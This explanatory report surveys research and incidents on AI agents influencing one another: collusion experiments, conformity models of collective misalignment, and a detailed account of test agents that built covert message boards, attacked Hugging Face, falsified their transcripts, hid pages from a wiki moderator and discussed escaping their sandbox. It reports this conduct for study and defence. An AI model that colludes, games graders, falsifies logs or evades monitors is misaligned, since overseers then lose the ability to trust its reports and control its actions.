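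An experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang, described in Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, showed both influence and shared tendencies among agents. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and were allowed to approve it only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. Across ten models, 94% of task sequences included joint rule-breaking. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated it openly. In 62.5% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent broke the rule and earned a reward, and its partner then followed. In 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents independently decided to ignore the rule.

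The two coding studies seem to rank the developers in opposite orders on how much their models copy. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never cheated, while OpenAI's models copied readily. In Hu and colleagues' first test, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The studies had no recipient model in common, so the results do not contradict each other. Resistance may have improved between versions. Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, though it still cheated in 44% of the cases where it revised a failed attempt.

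The tasks also differed in the options they gave a reluctant agent. Vaid's instructions named the forbidden conduct and offered a way to report the fault. Opus 5.5 reported it every time, so its clean record cannot be due to a lack of ability. Running the same models through both tests would show how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the task, but nobody has done this yet.

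## Can a group settle on a bad outcome when each member is sound?

A group of agents can settle on an outcome that its members show no preference for when tested alone, or even one they disfavour. Researchers have found this repeatedly in simple games and opinion polls among copies of one model. In most of these experiments neither outcome is better than the other, so there is much less evidence that groups of sound agents reach *bad* outcomes.

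### The naming game

In the naming game described earlier, Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random and had each choose a label. If the labels matched, both agents earned 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Before choosing, each agent read a record of its own and its partners' choices from its last five rounds. Every group settled on one label, and some labels won more often than others.

To find out where a group's preference comes from, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty record, Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The choice was still about even in the second interaction, with 48.7% for M, but M had reached 56.3% by the third.

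The imbalance arose because agents responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Agents that had mismatched twice, playing M and then Q, chose M 85% of the time in the third interaction. Agents that had mismatched twice playing Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. M then appeared in more matches, agents repeated what had matched, and all 40 groups ended on M. Similar biases appeared when the labels were random strings, and the third-interaction skew also appeared in a version of the model without instruction training.

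### Committed minorities

The researchers also tested how many *committed* agents, which always play the same label, it takes to overturn an established convention. The "stronger" label in this table is the one that more groups chose when they started without a convention.

| Model | First choices for the stronger label | Groups that settled on it | Committed agents needed to overturn it | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker label |
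|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 in 48 | 1 in 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 in 24 | 0 in 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 in 24 | 5 in 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 in 24 | 11 in 24 |

No single tipping point describes these models, whereas experiments with people have put it at about 25%. Llama-3.1 groups that started in full agreement on the weaker label abandoned it without any committed agents. Llama-3 groups needed one committed agent, although the agents in those groups had a shorter memory and the researchers ran that test only three times. Overturning the stronger label in Llama-2 groups required two thirds of the group to be committed agents.

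Claude's result is weaker evidence of a group bias than the others. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and Claude's two labels were equally easy to overturn.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might then be reproducing published findings instead of forming their own convention.

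Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had recognised a different game. When asked, every model they tested assumed it faced one opponent. In a large population, sticking to the first label that worked would hinder agreement, because different pairs would start with different labels. They also pointed out that an agent following a memorised script would not give up an established convention under pressure from a minority.

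The objection partly weakens the claim that agreement arises spontaneously, since models that know the game have a reason to repeat what works. It explains much less about why Llama-3.1 groups switch from Q to M. An operator would also face the same group outcome wherever the agents' habits came from. But if the habits come from textbook games, they may not appear in work that doesn't look like a game.

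### Larger groups and more certain outcomes

The same researchers, with Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then tested what happens as the group grows (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). They used 11 pairs of words with social meaning and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They found that interaction could change an individual bias in three ways.

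Interaction between agents could amplify a bias they already had, as with "American" and "Mexican", where groups chose "Mexican" more reliably than single agents did. It could also create a bias in agents that started out neutral, as with "White" and "African", or override the agents' own preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". In older mathematical versions of the naming game, where agents have a fixed bias, interaction only amplifies that bias.

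The direction also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of three-agent groups settled on "African", compared with 72.0% of groups of ten, 98.1% of groups of 100 and practically 100% of groups of 1,000. A tester who ran five groups of ten would see all five settle on the same word only about 20% of the time, and could easily conclude that the outcome was random. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White").

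### Predicting the group from one agent's habits

Running 10,000 language models through hundreds of rounds would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues replaced the agents with a lookup table. With two labels and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each label. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups of real models.

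For very large groups, they could dispense with individual agents altogether. A *mean-field* calculation ignores who meets whom and tracks only the share of the population in each memory state. If $x_k$ is the share in state $k$, it changes according to

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term subtracts agents that leave state $k$ when they interact, and the second adds those that enter it. In a random pair, the first agent is in state $i$ and the second in state $j$ with probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that their meeting puts the first agent in state $k$.

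The equation leaves out chance, because in a huge population the lucky and unlucky meetings cancel out. Since every agent starts with an empty memory, the population follows a single path to a single outcome. An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of mixes of memory states from which the population reaches it. A few early coincidences can push a small group out of one basin and into the other. This becomes less likely as the group grows, and above a certain size the simulations always ended where the equation predicted.

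For most word pairs, the group ended in full agreement on one word. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" were an exception, and stayed mixed because full agreement on either word was unstable.

The method predicts the group's choice entirely from the behaviour of one agent, if that agent is tested in all 1,365 memory states and not just with an empty memory. This complicates the claim that the members are unbiased, because the bias was already in how each agent responded to its history. A test of a single agent can reveal this bias if the test includes what other agents have done, which standard robustness tests usually omit.

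### When everyone can see the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group one partner at a time. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead showed each agent the opinions of all the others. The agents had no memory and earned no points. The program picked one of 50 agents at random, showed it the other 49 agents' opinions in shuffled order, and asked it which of two opinions it wanted to support. The researchers repeated this many times for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from gun control to pizza versus pasta.

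Two forces explained the answers. Agents tended to follow the majority, and they had a bias towards one of the two opinions. Let $m$ be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group, so that $m$ is 1 when all support A and −1 when all support B. The chance that an agent picks A is then

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}.$$

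The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The parameter $\beta$ is the strength of conformity. At $\beta = 0$ agents choose at random, and at high values even a slim majority sways them. The bias $h$ has the same effect as showing the agent a larger majority for A than there really is. The formula fitted almost all the models and opinion pairs. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

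One case used Gemma 3 27B, with "gender self-identification" as opinion A and "biological sex classification" as B. Groups that started evenly divided always moved to A. When 35 of the 50 agents started with B, some groups ended on A and others on B. When 45 started with B, nearly all groups ended on B, the opinion the model otherwise disfavoured.

The values $\beta = 2.5$ and $h = 0.25$ roughly reproduce this pattern. They are illustrative and were not fitted to the experiment.

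| Agents starting with A and B | Share supporting A | Chance that the next agent picks A | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 50% | 78% | Towards A |
| 15 and 35 | 30% | 32% | Nearly balanced |
| 5 and 45 | 10% | 6% | Towards B |

For the last row, $m = (5-45)/50 = -0.8$, so $P = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[2.5(-0.8+0.25)]+1\} \approx 0.06$. A group moves towards A when the probability that an agent picks A is higher than the share of agents who already support it. In this example, the probability and the share are equal at about 28%, or 14 of the 50 agents. With fewer supporters, conformity outweighs the bias towards A and the group moves towards B.

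If the bias is strong enough, no such point exists. A group can remain on the disfavoured opinion only if $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$, ignoring its sign, is below

$$h_c(\beta) = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 2.5$ this limit is 0.36. If $h$ were 0.4, an agent would pick A 12% of the time even with 10% support, and the group would return to A. Gemma did this with "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", always returning to renewable energy.

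More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept that opinion from those on which they recovered.

### After the manipulators leave

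The researchers then added stubborn agents that always supported B and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary ones to B, and the ordinary agents stayed there after the stubborn ones were removed. On renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. No agent remembered the episode in either case, but the list of opinions persisted, and each agent read it before choosing and then helped to maintain it.

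The number needed follows from the same law. If $z$ is the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, and $s$ is 1 when they support A and −1 when they support B, the overall opinion that agents see settles where

$$m_{\text{tot}} = \tanh[\beta(m_{\text{tot}}+h)] + z(s-m_{\text{tot}}).$$

The tipping point is the value of $z$ at which the solution near the group's current opinion disappears. The bias makes it harder to push the group away from A than to bring it back. With the illustrative values above, a group of 50 that supports A tips to B at $z \approx 0.56$, or 28 agents stubbornly supporting B. If the group is stuck on B, it tips back at $z \approx 0.07$, so four agents stubbornly supporting A would be enough.

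This asymmetry makes the stuck state seem less alarming, provided that someone notices the group is stuck and knows which way to push it. De Marzo and colleagues stress that an attacker might need few agents, sometimes fewer than 10%, but in their gender example the 35 stubborn agents were 41% of all agents present. An attacker might need fewer accounts in practice, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few very active accounts can look like a majority.

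### How far the law extends

The S-shaped response held across five wordings of the prompt and group sizes from 20 to 500, though changing the wording could move an opinion pair across the limit. Larger groups tended to have a weaker bias and equal or stronger conformity, so they may be somewhat easier to trap. Larger models within a family also usually conformed more. All nine models are now old, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning or set it to its minimum in the models that have it, so the law describes quick answers better than ones reached through long reasoning.

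De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that majority-following fades above a critical group size, around 50 for Llama-3-70B and at least about 1,000 for more capable models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) retested this with six models and concluded that the limit comes from how well a model can judge the balance of opinion from a long list. Giving agents a ready-made tally might therefore remove the limit.

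Tipping points may also depend on agents seeing the whole group. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours. In the models tested, the agents' own bias far outweighed their neighbours' influence. As De Nobili made the models' answers more random, agreement changed gradually, not abruptly as it would under strong conformity. A group like this would mostly express a bias its members already have.

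### When is a mismatch harmful?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a population of agents can become collectively misaligned even if each agent is aligned when tested alone. They call a group misaligned when it holds the opinion opposite to its own bias. This definition covers a group that leans towards pizza and settles on pasta, but not a group that shares a harmful bias and acts on it. Conformity could even improve the outcome by pulling agents away from a bad bias.

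Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice, which they distinguish from a departure from human values. They make no claim about which words a group ought to choose.

The tasks also give agents little information. In the naming game, the goal is to match, so an agent that copies its partners is doing what the prompt asks. In the opinion polls, the only information agents have is what other agents think. Neither task includes evidence against the majority, a rule that forbids one of the options, or an action with consequences. These results show that a group's choice can't be inferred from its members' first answers, but they leave open whether a group would override a safety rule.

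The experiments on rule-breaking described earlier bear more directly on that question. Reports from teammates made rule-breaking much more common in Laurmaa's simulated finance team, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. Conformity can evidently affect behaviour that matters, but how often a model follows a majority on pizza is probably a poor guide to how often it will follow one into breaking a rule.

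### Groups with something at stake

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 kinds of group failure, including collusion, conformity and deference to authority. The researchers gave agents tasks in which someone could lose. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame led the study, which has a co-author at Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research lists the paper under an earlier title, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

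In one test, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each. In each of ten rounds, the agents set their prices and could message one another, and the cheapest seller made the sale. Competition should push the price down towards 10. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when the prompt also gave the sellers a patient personality focused on the long term.

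Nobody told the sellers to cooperate, and each pursued the profit it had been told to maximise, so buyers could be overcharged without any agent disobeying. With so few runs, however, even the gap between none and three would arise by chance about one time in six. Also, rising prices alone don't show that the sellers deterred one another from undercutting, which the study's own definition of collusion requires.

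In another test, three agents, A, B and C, needed the same graphics processor. Each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost \$30 each, and every hour after that cost \$150. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A did this for C and never for B, in several cases explaining that it was "creating an ally". C often returned the favour. When these moves were free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish.

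The result was unfair to B, but the study's own figures make it hard to argue that the group did worse. Without queue-jumping, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours. None of the agents could then have completed the second stage, so they would have finished no jobs, whereas the alliance finished two.

Huang and colleagues also tested how groups reach decisions. In repeated discussions, the majority could win over a moderator that initially opposed it. When one participant was presented as an authority, other agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that participant's view. This is closer to a safety failure than the naming game is, because the agents abandoned a standard they were supposed to follow.

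The study claims that "existing agent-level safeguards alone" cannot prevent such risks. Its evidence is that warnings in the agents' instructions, such as to behave fairly or not to collude, often failed when agents still benefited from breaking the norm. This is good reason to doubt that warnings are enough, but warnings are a weak safeguard, and the result provides little evidence about models trained to resist a majority or keep to a standard.

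When the researchers changed the group's rules by charging \$80 for moving another agent up the queue, the alliance became temporary and they counted fewer cases of monopoly. But only A finished its job, so the number of finished jobs fell from two to one. Only four hours remained at the lower price, too few for B's first stage, and B had \$180 when that stage would have cost \$900 at the higher price.

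## What has been seen in real deployments?

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined an attack on the site. Investigators traced some ideas from one agent to another. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so some of the behaviour that seemed to spread between agents probably arose in each of them separately.

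### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran on its internal network. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a secret string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone.

The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to the messages the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes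 the two models as comparable in scale.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and it left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing the test and believed a grader would check their transcripts and reject the shortcut. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI was not running it, and according to METR the flag alone would have earned a perfect score.

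The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some took part only briefly. Among all agents that ever used the board, the share was about 58%.

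OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. It writes in its technical report that a monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier version of the message board, and that they advised there was no need to stop the test. The company detected suspicious activity from the July attack only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

The agents ran without the system prompts and cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding its standard product prompt and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Ordinary customers therefore can't use the incident to estimate how likely such an attack is.

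### What the agents wrote about one another

Many agents responded excitedly to finding the board. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. They called one another "peers" and the group a "collective". One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of its two reasons, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, only the second depended on other agents.

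METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration without a specific aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
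| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and an agent's stated reasons can leave out the influence of its peers, as the Check Point experiment showed. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined because they learned from the board that the attack had worked, which gave them a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

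Some agents acted against their own interests for the group. Certain experiments could ruin an agent's chance of completing its task, so coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little of their budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance, but others urged it to go ahead and it agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." Another wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A shared task can explain why many agents cheat, but it can't easily explain why an agent would give up its own result for others, which requires contact between them.

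Members of the board also restrained one another, though rarely. One agent asked for permission to email a researcher through a compromised account, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting what was happening, and none of them tried.

### Reasons to do the same thing

Identical agents with identical tasks may find the same shortcut without any contact. OpenAI's own investigation turned up several common causes of this kind.

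The test itself was one factor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they could reason about their task.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to situations where the tool was missing. In some training runs, agents had improvised their own communication channels and earned rewards when they used them, which reinforced the habit. In May, one agent that needed a file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

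On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software service, which erased the old messages. Agents in the next test runs set up a new board within a day of starting. They could not have learned the idea by reading the old one, but the research model had trained while earlier boards existed, so a practice that began among some agents may have become a tendency of the model behind later ones. A record of who read which message would not show this kind of spread.

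The Cooperative AI Foundation analysed the incident before METR's findings were available. It distinguished behaviour that spreads from agent to agent from behaviour that comes from a shared environment, where one feature changes many agents at once. An impossible task is an environmental cause. The Foundation also noted that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents exposed to the board were therefore probably more receptive than average, and an adoption probability estimated from them would be too high for other agents.

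A comparison with agents that never found the board would help, but METR's data were not suited to one. Most of its transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, and OpenAI had picked the others because they showed signs of the intrusion. The data also cannot show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents tried to cheat in the same ways on their own.

The foundation's author, Will Anderson, also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and because attempts to remove such groups leave the most persistent ones behind. He counts the rebuilt message board as an example of this persistence. But OpenAI had wiped the earlier board completely, so no surviving group carried over the tendency to build one. The tendency either persisted in the model or arose again from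 the task. Anderson calls the evidence mixed, since the agents remained focused on their test.

### Who copied whom?

Timing can help distinguish contagion from a common cause. If a behaviour spreads by contact, agents should take it up only after exposure. The rise from 20% to over 90% fits this pattern, since it followed the news of a successful attack, and agents that arrived later joined quickly. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have independently found the same route into the same company within hours.

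Many agents can also change together because of an outside event. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an external process shut them down, though on a graph this looks like a sudden loss of interest.

METR had stronger evidence, a record of which agents had read which messages. It tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and concluded from this that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. METR could then often tell whether an agent had seen an idea before using it.

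The first four mailboxes on the board look alike, and without the transcripts they would look like a single chain of copying. An agent set up the first, a personal mailbox, on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the board had become crowded. In its reasoning, it treated the mailbox as a new convention that it might introduce, so METR regards this as an independent invention. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within about seven minutes, another agent had looked at it and set up its own, referring in its reasoning to the new convention. This was the earliest clear case of copying that METR found.

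The agents could be wrong about how messaging had spread. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a separate board about five hours earlier. When replies to its note began to arrive, it apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and did not realise that its note had prompted them.

A technique could also be invented without spreading. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts before the technique became known, although METR's reconstructed times may be slightly off. None of those versions spread. Then one agent posted a package that others could run directly, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something. The number eventually reached at least 96, about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that fixed files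 spread better than content that agents had to write out again.

Much of the spread was closer to delegation than to imitation. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. These agents took up a behaviour because of another agent, but a test of whether they copy what they see would not measure their willingness to take orders.

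METR's conclusions about reasoning and motives are less certain than its counts. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These readers often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. One agent had submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face under a misleading description. One reader did not point out the deception, and a second suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may fail together.

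### The German wiki

In September 2026, researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also used a public website as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEWiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The team rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 names shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

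Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gives a timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator removed them on 2 June. On 16 June activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. Three days into the surge, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies whose names started with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

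The agents clearly reacted to what others had left on the site, but it is much less clear how far any behaviour spread from one agent to another. About three quarters of the edits fell in a single week, which could mean that agents were drawing one another in, or simply that OpenAI had started a large batch of runs. On the Hugging Face board, numbers jumped whenever a new batch started. The 3,700 names may not correspond to 3,700 agents, since the agents chose their own names.

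An edit history records who wrote something but not who read it. Without transcripts, an outsider can't tell whether an agent reached DSEWiki by following another agent's link, by searching for a page that anyone could edit, or because of something in its training.

Similar wording is some evidence of contact between agents, but it is weaker than it looks when the agents are copies of one model. Messages on the Hugging Face board began with "zz", which resembles the backup pages on the wiki. The wiki agents wanted to escape an alphabetical purge, whereas METR believes the others used the prefix because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. METR also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider to follow, possibly because both sides were instances of the same model. Such agents may also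 write alike without copying each other. A shared mistake, or an arbitrary string that two agents would be unlikely to produce independently, is better evidence of contact.

The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which it calls the "wiki incident", and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, the company said the industry has no real standard for reporting misbehaviour in training or testing that doesn't resemble a conventional security breach. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer.

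Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers who have since looked for more such sites claim to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. If the finds are genuine, they show that agents often improvise public channels, but a few posts on unconnected sites are at least as consistent with agents inventing the practice independently as with it spreading between them.

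### Other companies and other networks

The Cooperative AI Foundation recounts that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Using another agent's account is good evidence of contact, because the second agent needs something the first one made. It does not show that the first agent's example made the second more willing to misbehave. As with the OpenAI agents, the ones that found each other may already have been looking for a way around the rules.

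The foundation also discusses GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. Anthropic disclosed this in November 2025. The group split its operation into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. Together the agents did something that each might have refused to do alone, but no behaviour had to spread between them, because the hackers had assigned every part.

Moltbook, the social network that Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated in their simulation, is a more ordinary deployment. They searched the real site and found attempts to spread behaviours, but none that were very successful. This agrees with their simulation and is somewhat reassuring. But a search of public posts can miss an agent that stores an idea and acts on it elsewhere. It can also produce false positives, because agents that start with the same model and default files may write similar posts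 without having read one another's.

Deliberate tests avoid some of this ambiguity. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested a live internal platform with over 100 agents and saw messages spread from agent to agent over several hops. Testers who plant the first message know its wording and when it entered the network, so they can recognise it several agents later. Planted messages can't show how often agents would start such a chain on their own. The only evidence on that so far comes from incidents that weren't set up to be measured.

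## Does making each agent harder to manipulate stop the spread?

Making each agent harder to manipulate can stop the spread if it lowers the adoption probability enough to bring $R$ below 1, where large outbreaks can't sustain themselves. How far the probability must fall depends on how many other agents each carrier reaches and which agents remain easy to manipulate, and testing a single agent doesn't measure either of these.

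### How many agents need hardening?

Suppose an operator *hardens* some of its agents, for instance by retraining them or adding a warning to their prompts, so that they are less likely to adopt a behaviour. Let $f$ be the share of agents it hardens and $e$ the fraction of their susceptibility that the hardening removes. With random contacts, a share $f$ of all exposures falls on hardened agents, which adopt with probability $(1-e)q$. The other exposures fall on agents that still adopt with probability $q$. The average adoption probability is then

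$$(1-f)\,q + f(1-e)\,q = (1-fe)\,q.$$

$R$ shrinks by the same factor, to $(1-fe)R$. It is below 1 when

$$f \times e > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same condition to work out how many people to vaccinate. If $R$ is 3, an operator has to harden more than two-thirds of its agents to stop the spread, even if the hardening is perfect.

| *R* before hardening | Share to harden if *e* = 100% | If *e* = 90% | If *e* = 75% |
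|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 89% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | Not achievable |
| 21 | 95% | Not achievable | Not achievable |

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives early reproduction numbers from 1.3 to 2.1. At those values, stopping the spread would require perfectly hardening 24% to 53% of the assistants. The last row uses the much higher reproduction number that Zhang and colleagues projected for Kimi-K2.5 agents.

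Hardening that falls short of the threshold still helps all the agents, including those that nobody hardened. Suppose a large population has random contacts and an $R$ of 3, and each agent adopts the behaviour at most once. The standard epidemic equation predicts that a large outbreak will reach 94% of the agents if none are immune. If half are immune, the equation predicts that it will reach 58% of the other half.

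Hulst, Pong‐Wong and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about farm animals in *Estimation of Genetic Variance and Breeding Values for Infectious Disease Susceptibility*. Animals that are less likely to catch a disease also infect fewer others, because they are infected less often. Classical breeding theory leaves out this effect and predicts that progress slows as a disease becomes rare. Models that include transmission predict much larger gains, and that breeding could even eradicate a disease.

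Software is also easier to protect than livestock, because a developer can update every copy of a model at once. With $f$ close to 1 and $R$ at 3, hardening only has to remove 67% of susceptibility to stop the spread. The short system-prompt warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested did better, stopping all four of their self-spreading instructions.

However, $e$ describes one behaviour arriving in one form. Hardening that makes agents 90% less likely to follow a stranger's instructions may leave them just as likely to copy a colleague's code, and then $R$ for cheating would not change. Models can also resist imitation. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, but testers have to measure this resistance separately from resistance to instructions.

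The threshold also assumes that $q$ is constant. If agents conform to a majority, making each one harder to manipulate might stop a behaviour that starts in any single agent, but the behaviour could still spread through the group if it starts in several agents at once.

### The same average robustness, two outcomes

A hypothetical population contains equal numbers of two models. The resistant model adopts a behaviour in 5% of exposures and the susceptible one in 40%. Half of the agents write to a shared folder and each expose 20 others, while the rest work on private tasks and each expose one. Exposures are split evenly between the two models.

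If the resistant model has the shared folder,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 \times 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 \times 1) = 0.7.$$

If the susceptible model has it,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 \times 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 \times 1) \approx 4.0.$$

Both cases have an average adoption probability of 22.5% and an average reach of 10.5, but the behaviour dies out in one and can spread through most of the population in the other. Testing each model alone would give the same results for both cases.

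To see why the calculation takes this form, follow a single exposure. It lands on a random agent, which adopts the behaviour with probability $q$ and then exposes $d$ others. One exposure therefore leads to $q \times d$ further exposures on average, and $R$ is the mean of that product over all agents. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

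$$R = \overline{q\,d} = \bar{q}\,\bar{d} + \text{Cov}(q,d).$$

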